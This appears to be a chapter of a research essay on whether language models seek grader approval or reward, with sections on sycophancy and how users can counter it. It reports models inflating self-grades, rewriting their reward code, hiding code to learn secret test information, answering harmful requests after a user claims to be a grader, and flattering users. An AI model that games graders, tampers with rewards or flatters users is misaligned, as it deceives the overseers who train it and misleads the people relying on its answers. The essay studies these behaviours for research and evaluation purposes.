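So far the model has had to satisfy a separate grader. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) instead used the grade the model gave itself as the reward. *Wireheading* means interfering with how reward is measured rather than doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

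The incentive is easy to work out. Suppose that a model can always give itself full marks, worth a reward of 1, and that honest marking earns at most $r$, which is less than 1. Future rewards count for less by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. Full marks at every step are worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Marking honestly once and then giving full marks is worth at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

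$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r$$

A model whose honest mark would be 0.2 therefore gains 0.8 by inflating it, however much or little it values the future.

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral (7B), to do simple arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles. In one condition the models graded their own answers and received the grade as their reward. In another they also graded their answers, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

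Grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it was not. On film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, the excess was about 0.20 with the grade as reward and near zero or negative without it. The prompts were the same in both conditions, so the link between grade and reward must have caused the extra inflation.

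The 0.55 is a poor measure of ordinary overconfidence, though. The researchers scored summaries by how many words and phrases they shared with a reference summary, and even a good summary may share only some of them. A model that rated a decent summary 0.7 would therefore look badly overconfident.

In the self-grading condition, Llama's accuracy on summaries was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 under ordinary training. It was lower because the update rule described earlier used a single number to strengthen or weaken both the answer and the grade, and that number no longer depended on how good the answer was. A model can still learn a task while inflating its grades, as Mistral did on arithmetic, where it reached an accuracy of 0.75.

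This is strong evidence that reward can make a model praise its own work, but weak evidence that the model seeks reward. Training rewarded high grades, so it made them more likely whether or not the model had any belief about where its reward came from. The inflation may not be ownership bias either, because the researchers did not ask the models to grade answers they hadn't written. A model trained this way might give full marks to anything.

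### Tampering with the reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model that had learned milder tricks would tamper with its reward. The researchers trained an early Claude model in a series of settings that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, from political flattery to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in only the handful of trials that Turner cites, but nobody had trained it to do so.

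The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable, have had much more reinforcement learning, and have more ways to interfere with a test. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about a secret set of tests, and METR found a higher cheating rate than for any other public model it had tested in that setup. Although the model targeted information the grader kept hidden, by Turner's test this would count as gaming the task unless the model was after the reward signal itself.

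### Users who claim to be graders

If a model acts on its beliefs about graders, a user might be able to influence it by claiming to be one. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b. Some harmful requests began with a paragraph from "John", who claimed to score the model's answers during training. He said he gave low scores to hedging and partial answers, and asked the model to keep the conversation secret.

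Before further training, the model gave no harmful answers to the 313 test requests, with or without John's paragraph. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests that included the paragraph and penalise it for answering those that did not. By the end, it gave harmful answers to 96% of the test requests with the paragraph and to under 1% without it.

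In 94% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning cited the grader's wish for full answers as a reason to comply. In 22%, it mentioned that the conversation might be a test. So models can cite a claimed grader as a reason for breaking their rules, but training had already rewarded this model for responding to the claim. The experiment did not include the models trained to follow a written constitution, which most of the paper is about.

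The model had learned more than a fixed phrase, since it also gave harmful answers after a paraphrase that avoided the original key words. Versions in which the user denied being a grader affected it less, but they still had some effect, which suggests that it was partly reacting to the topic or wording and not only to the claim.

The model's stated reason may also have had little to do with why it complied. In the paper's main experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps, although the prompts mentioned no grader. By the end of a longer run, only 34% of its harmful answers came with reasoning that its rules did not apply, compared with 92% for models that had first learned a constitution. The same kind of reward produced the same behaviour with quite different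 justifications, depending on the prompt and the earlier training.

The document method could help show whether the model is acting on a belief about graders or out of habit. Researchers could take the model that answers John and train one copy on documents in which graders like John reward full answers, and another on documents in which they reward refusals. If both copies kept complying, John's paragraph would be acting as a trigger. If only the first did, the model's belief about what graders reward would be affecting its decision.

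## How could a stake be measured?

Højmark and colleagues measured one kind of stake on one kind of task by planting opposite beliefs about a grader in two copies of a model. An experiment that covers the other kinds needs a definition of having a stake in an outcome so that its results can be interpreted clearly. Researchers who study agents with causal diagrams have proposed several definitions, all of which can apply to the outcome here, a grader accepting a particular answer.

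### An incentive to win acceptance

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, represent a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It contains the decision, the *utility* (whatever the decision-maker is supposed to maximise) and any other variables that matter. The decision-maker has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable is a way to change the utility. This is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. In training on approval, the path is short:

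$$\text{answer} \to \text{acceptance} \to \text{reward}$$

The exact definition separates an answer's effect on acceptance from its other effects. Let $A$ be acceptance, $U$ the utility and $x$ the prompt. $A_d$ is the verdict that answer $d$ would have received, and $U_{A_d}$ is the utility if the verdict is $A_d$ but everything else stays as it was. An incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some answer $d$ gives

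$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{A_d} \mid x] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid x]$$

Suppose a grader accepts a pleasing answer 60% of the time and an accurate one 40% of the time, and acceptance earns a reward of 1. The best policy gives the pleasing answer and earns 0.6 on average. If it gave the same answer but received the accurate answer's verdicts, it would earn 0.4. The reward depends on the verdicts, so there is an incentive to win acceptance. If the reward came from an answer key instead, changing the verdicts would not affect it and there would be no such incentive.

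It matters whose acceptance lies on the causal path from a model's output to its reward. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which gives it an incentive to change users' opinions if this makes them click more. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences. Changing opinions then doesn't increase the reward, although the system still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks. Ordinary RLHF resembles this second design because the reward comes from a reward model's prediction. The training creates an incentive to score highly on the reward model, but no later user's belief is on the path to the reward. If training rewards the reactions of the person in the conversation, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' simulated users, that person's acceptance is on the path too.

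Everitt and colleagues also define a *response incentive*. A variable has one if every optimal policy changes its decision when the variable changes, which is possible only if the decision-maker gets some information about the variable. If graders' tastes vary and the prompts contain clues to them, the best policy adapts to each grader. Without clues, the best policy suits graders on average, which requires only an approval-shaped bias. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues' models became lenient with everyone when they couldn't tell who wanted validation, and selective when the prompts included this information.

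These definitions can't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe the best policy for a given reward, and a trained model may be far from that policy. Like the National Academies' definition of a conflict of interest, they describe a situation, so conduct has to be measured separately.

### Would the model act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that fits a pipe blocks the water, but it would not change shape if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. In the paper's main example, a mouse chooses between left and right on an icy floor that sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese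 is on the left 90% of the time instead, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left.

To write this in symbols, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the causal diagram. Let $\tilde{A}$ be the rule that connects answers with acceptance, and $\tilde{D}$ the policy that chooses the answers. The arrow

$$\tilde{A} \to \tilde{D}$$

means that changing what graders accept changes the policy. Whether this arrow exists depends on what counts as the system. A thermostat keeps switching on the heater in a cold room even if somebody has rewired the heater to cool, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not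 the finished policy, whose weights no longer change.

This distinction matches the difference between an approval-shaped bias and reward-seeking. If developers changed what raters accept and trained the model again, they would get a different policy, so the training process adapts to acceptance even if the model does not. A reward-seeking model adapts by itself when it learns that the grader's preferences have changed. Planting beliefs by training on documents also changes the weights, but it doesn't reward the model for following the preferences the documents describe. If the model then follows them, it must already have had some tendency to use such information.

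In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test of whether an agent intends an outcome. The agent intends it if another action would be just as good with that outcome guaranteed. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive.

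One way to test for a stake is to guarantee acceptance and see whether the model's answer changes. If a model gives a pleasing but doubtful answer, but would give the accurate one if it believed that the grader would accept both, then acceptance was a reason for the pleasing answer. If it would still give the pleasing answer, it may be acting out of habit or for some other reason. An action can also have several reasons that are only sufficient together. Ward and colleagues give the example of a donor who wants to help, to look good and to save tax, and who would keep the money if donating brought only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing acceptance might therefore reveal a motive without showing that it was the only one.

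### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn a related idea into a number. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares how well two assumptions predict a system's choices: that it pursues a given goal with some degree of skill, and that it chooses at random. For a single choice among $n$ options, it is

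$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\lambda(d \mid x) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\lambda(d \mid x) \propto e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, x]}$$

$\lambda$ represents skill, and the formula uses the value that best predicts the system's choices. The prediction $\pi_\lambda$ has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$ and every answer equally likely to begin with.

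MacDermott and colleagues work out the score for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80% and has an average log-probability of −0.50. A random guess has −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69. A model choosing between two answers would also score 0.19 if 80% of its choices were the answer the grader accepts, and 0.69 if all of them were.

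The score depends heavily on which cases the researchers include. A model that always gives the confident answer scores 0.69 for pursuing acceptance if every grader in the test likes confidence. If half the graders like caution, the same model is accepted only half the time and scores zero, because it ignores who is grading. Researchers can therefore use a test with both kinds of grader to distinguish a fixed habit from behaviour that changes with the grader. The test also has to include wrong answers that graders accept and right answers that they reject. Otherwise, a model that pursues accuracy will score as highly as one that pursues acceptance.

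A model that always chose the answer the grader would reject would also score 0.69, so the researchers need to check whether the model favors accepted or rejected answers. In a grid-world experiment, MacDermott and colleagues found that a policy's score for reaching a goal fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success was then weaker evidence of trying. A grader who accepts almost anything would therefore make a poor test. MacDermott and colleagues also warn against scoring a language model on the text it outputs. Any policy that always does the same thing counts as fully directed at its own actions, so the target here has to be the grader's verdict.

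A model may score low on a test of whether it pursues acceptance only because it couldn't work out what the grader would accept. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates ability from willingness by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has, and finds that most models are not fully goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also begins with tests of ability, then looks for information about the goal in an agent's internal activity. Researchers studying acceptance could first have the model predict the grader's verdicts, then score only the cases it predicts correctly.

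### What would a model give up?

A model that prefers acceptance when there is no penalty for it may have only a weak stake in it. Researchers can measure the strength of the stake by adding a penalty and testing how large it can get before the model stops choosing acceptance, as biologists test how much cold an animal will endure for better food.

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted this method for nine language models. The models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3, received that many points, and were told to maximise their points. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine chose 3 every time, so they could follow the instructions. In one version, the prompt added that choosing 3 would bring a momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. In another, it said that choosing 2 would bring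 pleasure. Each model played 50 times at each level.

The researchers then fitted a curve to the choices and calculated where the probability of choosing 3 crossed one half:

$$P(\text{choose 3}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 s)}}, \qquad s^* = -\frac{b_0}{b_1}$$

Here $s$ is the intensity of the pain or pleasure and $s^*$ is the *switch point*. On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ maximised points when the pain was mild and avoided the pain when it was severe. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave up points for pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suggest this may be because it was trained to be helpful and the user had asked for points.

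The wording affected the choices. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to maximising points when the pain was described as "excruciating". In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which repeated the task, a small Gemma model often gave up points for pleasure described in numbers but rarely for pleasure described in words.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes that might matter more to an AI system, such as losing computing power, deletion, closer human oversight or free time. They included an intensity of zero, where the prompt mentions the outcome but it doesn't occur, to catch models that only react to words like "deletion". Intensity had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, but only five showed what the researchers considered a coherent preference.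 They also varied whether the game would continue, in case models were avoiding these outcomes to protect later points, but the results didn't fit a consistent strategy.

A similar game could measure the price of acceptance in accuracy. Suppose someone has drawn a ball from a bag of 60 red and 40 blue balls, and the user asks the model for its most likely colour. The model believes that the grader accepts only "blue". Answering "blue" lowers its chance of being right from 60% to 40%, a cost of 20 percentage points. Researchers can vary the cost by changing the mix of balls, and rule out a liking for one colour by swapping the colours. If $c$ is the cost in percentage points, they would fit

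$$\log \frac{P(\text{answer the grader accepts})}{P(\text{more accurate answer})} = b_0 + b_1 c$$

With made-up values of $b_0 = 1$ and $b_1 = -0.05$, the model would switch away from the grader's answer at a loss of 20 points. It would give the grader's answer 73% of the time with no loss and 27% of the time with a loss of 40 points. A model that chose answers only for accuracy would switch at any loss. The researchers would also need a version in which the grader has no favourite colour, because a model that matches its answers to the mix of balls would answer "blue" 40% of the time whatever the grader prefers.

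How much accuracy a model gives up for acceptance would show how much weight acceptance has in its choices, but not whether losing acceptance is bad for the model. Nothing actually happened to the models in these games. Keeling and colleagues say their results are consistent with models imitating human choices by representing how strongly pain motivates people, without being motivated by pain themselves. They add that even a representation that did motivate a model might involve no feeling. Similarly, a model that gave up accuracy for acceptance might only be imitating people, or it might be motivated by acceptance without feeling anything.

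### Combining the tests

No single comparison can separate all the senses of a stake, but one experiment could combine several. The researchers would prepare a set of questions, each with a doubtful answer in two versions that make the same claim, one hedged and one not. The model would choose which version to send to the grader and say how likely the claim is to be right. For some questions it would also play the game above, to measure the price. The wording of the answers would stay fixed while the researchers changed the following:

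| What changes | Conditions | What a change in behaviour suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent author of the answer | The model; another model of similar ability | Ownership bias |
| Grader's taste | Likes confidence; likes caution | Reward-seeking |
| Effect of acceptance | The verdict counts; nobody uses the verdict; every answer passes | Acceptance is a reason for the choice |
| Stage of training | Base model; after SFT; after preference training | An approval-shaped bias, if the shift appears whatever the grader likes |

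The first three rows give 12 conditions for each checkpoint. Testing all 12 is useful because some explanations can be told apart only by combining the rows. For instance, a model might follow the grader's taste because it seeks acceptance, or because it follows any preference it has learned about. If it seeks acceptance for what acceptance leads to, it should stop following the taste when nobody uses the verdict. If it values the verdict itself, it should continue in that case but stop when every answer passes. If it follows known preferences out of habit, it should continue in both cases.

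A test can vary both whether an answer appears to be the model's own and whether the verdict counts. A model with a simple ownership bias should rate its apparent answers more highly whether or not the verdict counts. If a model does so only when the verdict counts, it may be defending its answer to get a better result.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge other models' answers differently when told what their scores will lead to. Three models judged whether each of 1,520 answers was safe, and only one sentence in the prompt was changed. That sentence said either that low scores would lead to the judged model being retrained or shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The judges usually became more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful answers that DeepSeek-R1 classed as unsafe fell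 from 33.1% to 23.3% when it was told about the release.

The overall evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that 58 of 72 comparisons were lenient, but this count includes comparisons with no change, and some judges had already rated no refusals unsafe, so they couldn't become more lenient. The consequences also fell on the model being judged, so leniency doesn't show that the judge has a stake of its own. The combined test would need to state consequences for the model that gives the answer. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 written explanations found no mention of the consequences, which is a good reason to measure a model's choices rather than rely on the reasons it gives.

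### Controls

The checkpoints must come from the same model, since different models differ in much more than preference training. The researchers should present the questions to all of them as a plain script, then repeat the test in the chat format for the later checkpoints, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the format affects confidence. It would also help to train another copy of the SFT checkpoint on the same preference pairs with the labels shuffled. If this copy changed as much as the model trained on the real labels, the judgments of which answer was better could not have caused the change.

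A model's verdict on an answer may depend on who is named as its author. In the literary comparisons in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), authorship labels alone shifted AI evaluators' choices by about 26 percentage points towards work labelled as human. A model that rated its own answer below one credited to a person might therefore still have an ownership bias, hidden by a larger bias towards human authors. Crediting the other answer to a model of similar ability is a fairer comparison. The test should also include answers that model really wrote, some labelled correctly and some incorrectly, to separate the effect of the label from that of a familiar style.

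Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 models used as judges and found that a judge can pick the worse answer because of features such as position and length, even when the judge's internal activity contains the information needed to pick the better one. Hedged answers are usually longer, so the researchers would need to match the lengths of the two versions and vary their order. They could also check the model's internal activity for signs that it had the right answer. Otherwise, they might conclude that the model gave up accuracy to win acceptance when it had only made an ordinary error.

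The last control is for the model's awareness of being tested. Planting the tastes through documents makes a model less likely to recognise a test, and Højmark and colleagues found no clear case of a model doubting the planted beliefs. But they did not compare the models' responses to a broad range of unrelated prompts before and after document training. The combined test should include that comparison to check that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. Running the combined test with prompts that look like ordinary use would also show whether the results depend on the model thinking it is being tested.

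### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Researchers plant beliefs about a grader in copies of a model's SFT checkpoint and of its preference-trained version, then measure how often each sends a doubtful answer without hedging:

| Checkpoint | Grader likes confidence | Grader likes caution | Log-odds gap | Goal-directedness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 45% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.001 |
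| After preference training | 70% | 30% | 1.69 | 0.08 |

Højmark and colleagues measured this gap. After preference training, the odds of an unhedged answer are 5.4 times as high when the model believes that the grader likes confidence, compared with 1.2 times as high after SFT. With 300 answers in each condition, the 95% interval for the gap in log odds would be about 1.35 to 2.04 after preference training and −0.12 to 0.53 after SFT. The SFT interval includes zero, so that checkpoint might not respond to the grader at all. These intervals cover only chance variation in the answers. The researchers would have to repeat the document training to see how much the gaps vary between runs.

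The goal-directedness scores are based on a grader that always accepts the style it likes and rejects the other. The preference-trained model gets its outputs accepted 70% of the time in both conditions, so it scores only 0.08 out of a possible 0.69. Its behaviour clearly depends on the grader, but it is far from always doing what gets its outputs accepted.

Averaged over the two graders, the share of unhedged answers rises only from 42.5% to 50%. So preference training would have made the model slightly more assertive in general and much more responsive to the grader's apparent taste. A test that didn't vary the grader's taste would show little more than the general increase.

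This would be good evidence that reward-seeking increased between the two checkpoints, but the later checkpoint might instead have learned the documents' content better or become more responsive to anyone's preferences. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would need to test pairs of authorities that exclude the grader, as in the o3 experiment. They would also need to compare against the copy trained on shuffled labels before attributing the change to the raters' judgments.

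The result would not show how much accuracy the model would give up to win acceptance, because both versions of an answer make the same claim and are equally likely to be right. The model might hedge to please a cautious grader but refuse to give a less accurate answer to please one. The result also would not show whether the model favors its own answers, since the apparent author never changed. If the gap stayed at 1.69 when the model believed that every answer would pass, a habit of matching known tastes would explain it better than an attempt to win acceptance.

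## Whose interest does the bias serve, and how should the answers be weighed?

A test might show that a model's answers follow its grader's tastes without showing who gains when users accept those answers. The obvious candidate is the company that sells the model. Its assistant is supposed to give sound answers, but the company also has an interest in users enjoying the answers and coming back. The model can serve that interest without representing it, because the company chooses what training rewards.

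### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user's approval of one answer could therefore affect the next version of the model. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It gave no results from training without the ratings, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

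The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block future releases.

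Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from those the company wanted, since OpenAI's specification says that models shouldn't be sycophantic. A bias learned from approval would explain the behaviour even if the model had no goals. The company wanted a popular product and used a measure of popularity in training, and the result was worse than it intended.

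### People trust the model that agrees with them

Experiments with 2,405 people suggest that this pressure on developers goes beyond one update. In the first two experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

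People who received the approving replies rated themselves about 1 to 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about 0.5 to 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated these replies 9–15% higher for quality and trusted their source more. After the live chats, they rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher than people who had talked to the disapproving version.

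One experiment varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but its approval swayed them just as much. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more, so the belief that machines are disinterested may make flattery more effective. The researchers measured this belief but did not vary it.

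The experiments compared an approving model with one that called the user's behaviour morally unacceptable. There was no neutral adviser, so some of the difference may come from people disliking or resisting criticism. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it drives engagement, but they measured people's stated intentions to return, not actual use or revenue.

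### What "49% more often" means

The same paper compared 11 models with human advisers and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, a phrase that Fortune (2026) and other outlets repeated. The figure is in percentage points, so if people approved 39% of the time, models did so about 88% of the time, not the 58% that a relative difference would imply.

The counts appear in a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. They cover general requests for advice, and the researchers' measure leaves out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. These made up well over half of the replies from every model and from people. The table shows the result with and without them, averaged over the 11 models:

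| Share of replies that explicitly approved | People | Models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only clear verdicts | 39% | 87% | 48 points | 2.2 |
| Counting all replies | 12% | 25% | 13 points | 2.0 |

On either count, models approved about twice as often as people, but the gap in points depends heavily on which replies are included. The 49% is probably the average of this 48 and two other results. In those, models cleared 51% of the Reddit posters whom the community had blamed and endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers had selected posts where the community blamed the poster, and there was no human comparison for the harmful actions.

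### Developers also lose by it

Developers arguably lose customers and reputation when people notice sycophancy, which counts against the view that they profit from it. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, and some evidence from 2026 suggests that developers can and do limit sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found wide differences between commercial assistants, which suggests that competing for users doesn't force every company to the same level of sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites a document that records both the GPT-4o withdrawal and a training reward aimed at sycophancy.

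Recent models also resist wrong suggestions fairly well. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) found in *Did the Model Use That?* that a user's wrong suggestion swayed 11 frontier models on only 0.6–5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1–11.8% of questions about common misconceptions. On the same set of questions, the small open model Qwen3-8B was swayed 24% of the time. The frontier models may have been able to answer more of the questions correctly without the suggestion, so this does not prove that training against sycophancy caused the difference.

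Training models to be less sycophantic is at least possible. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models with separate rewards for resisting pressure, staying consistent, following the evidence in the prompt, avoiding mere agreement and being correct. This reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points, even though the training included no examples of it. But the study was academic work, so it doesn't show what companies do.

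The commercial penalty also depends on users noticing the flattery. People who tried OpenAI's update before its release liked it, and Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the approving replies were better advice. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin's account that developers deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. A company can therefore lose from obvious flattery but still gain when users take agreement for good judgment.

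### A witness who sides with whoever is asking

Readers can usually tell which way a source with a stake in the answer is biased. An adviser on commission overrates the expensive fund for every client, so every client can discount the advice in the same way. The direction of a sycophantic assistant's bias changes with the user. If two flatmates quarrel and each describes the quarrel to the same assistant, it may tell both of them that they were right, so each has to allow for a bias toward their own side.

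Bayes' rule shows how much an approving answer is worth. Before asking, a user has some odds of being in the right. The answer changes them as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{approval})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approval})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose the user is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the model approves of 51% of people who are in the wrong (the average in the Reddit test) and 90% of people who are in the right (a figure invented for this example). Approval then multiplies the odds that the user is right by 0.90/0.51, or about 1.8, which raises the chance from 50% to 64%. Disapproval is more informative. The model disapproves of 49% of people in the wrong and 10% of those in the right, so its disapproval raises the chance that the user is wrong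 from 50% to 83%.

A user should therefore take unprompted criticism from an agreeable model more seriously than its praise. But the user learns very little when a model withdraws an answer because they objected without giving a reason, since models often do that even when their first answer was right.

Other biases have a predictable direction. Many assistants overstate their confidence whoever is asking, and they tend to be more confident in answers that appear in their own turn of the conversation. Readers can allow for these biases by treating "certainly" as a matter of style and giving less weight to a model's favourable review of its own work.

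### Influence that models seldom mention

It would help if models said when a user's opinion had affected their answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 1,708 questions. Each prompt contained a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", and an instruction to finish with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it at most once in the four repeats.

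Nine of the eleven frontier models credited an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. The other two credited it more often, but also when it had made no difference:

| Model | Credited an influential suggestion | Credited one that made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
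| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

These cases include correct suggestions that improved the answer, so the problem is not limited to models adopting users' errors. A user who suggests X and hears X back may think an independent source has confirmed it, when the model has only repeated the user's guess.

Models may have no reliable way of knowing what they would have answered without the suggestion, which they would need to know to report its influence correctly. The low rates therefore don't show that models hide the influence. Training can improve the reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers, with the final lines corrected to match the results of the repeated questions. Its accuracy, averaged equally over influential and non-influential suggestions, rose from 49%, about chance, to 86%. The training didn't remove the influence, and about one in six of the model's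 reports were still wrong.

### Keeping one's own view out of the question

The simplest remedy is to ask without revealing the answer one expects. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, compared answers to about 42,000 factual questions with and without a user's opinion. All 14 open models did worse when the user stated a wrong opinion than when the user gave none. Average accuracy fell from about 57% without an opinion to 41% when the user attributed the wrong answer to an expert, and to 28% with the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" The last result may exaggerate the models' deference, since the question can be read as asking what "we" have just said.

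Opinions worded tentatively had the least effect. Claims of expertise, remarks about high stakes and warnings not to disappoint the user added little to the effect of the opinion itself. So a user who has to mention a guess should present it as a guess.

Withholding a view can lose accuracy, because correct opinions raised every model's accuracy. A user can avoid most of this loss by first asking the question without an opinion and then supplying evidence, which the model can assess on its merits. Withholding a view is harder in a personal dispute, where the way the user tells the story usually reveals which side they are on. Seo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models deferred more to opinions in the first person than in the third, so it may help to describe the quarrel as between two strangers.

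Telling the model not to be sycophantic is less dependable. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that this instruction reduced sycophancy only moderately and sometimes increased it. Asking models to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, and they still responded to genuine evidence. More invasive remedies can make models less responsive to evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

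Leaving one's own view out of a question mainly counters the bias towards agreement that training on approval can produce, and it works just as well if the model learned to agree from ordinary text. It also removes a clue that a reward-seeking model could use to work out what the user would approve of. It does not reduce overconfidence, and a model that has already answered may still favour its own answer.

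### Asking again elsewhere

Starting a fresh conversation removes the earlier answer from the context, along with the cue that the model wrote it. This counters ownership bias, as does presenting the model's answer as the user's. It also removes any opinion the user has revealed, unless the user repeats it. For high-stakes cases, Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the question without each piece of supplied information as an outside check, because a model's statement about what influenced it may be wrong.

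Such a rerun tests only whether the answer depended on the information. The weights are the same in every conversation, so a bias from approval training or a gap in knowledge will produce the same error each time. The user knows to look further if the answers differ, but matching answers may both be wrong.

A model with different weights may still make the same mistakes. Suppose two assistants are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. If they always fail on the same questions, both will be wrong on 20%, and the second opinion adds nothing. Real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between. All 11 models in Cheng and colleagues' study approved of users more readily than people did, which suggests that a second assistant is a poor check on flattery if it is given the same one-sided story. It should be more useful against ownership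 bias, since it has no earlier answer to favour.

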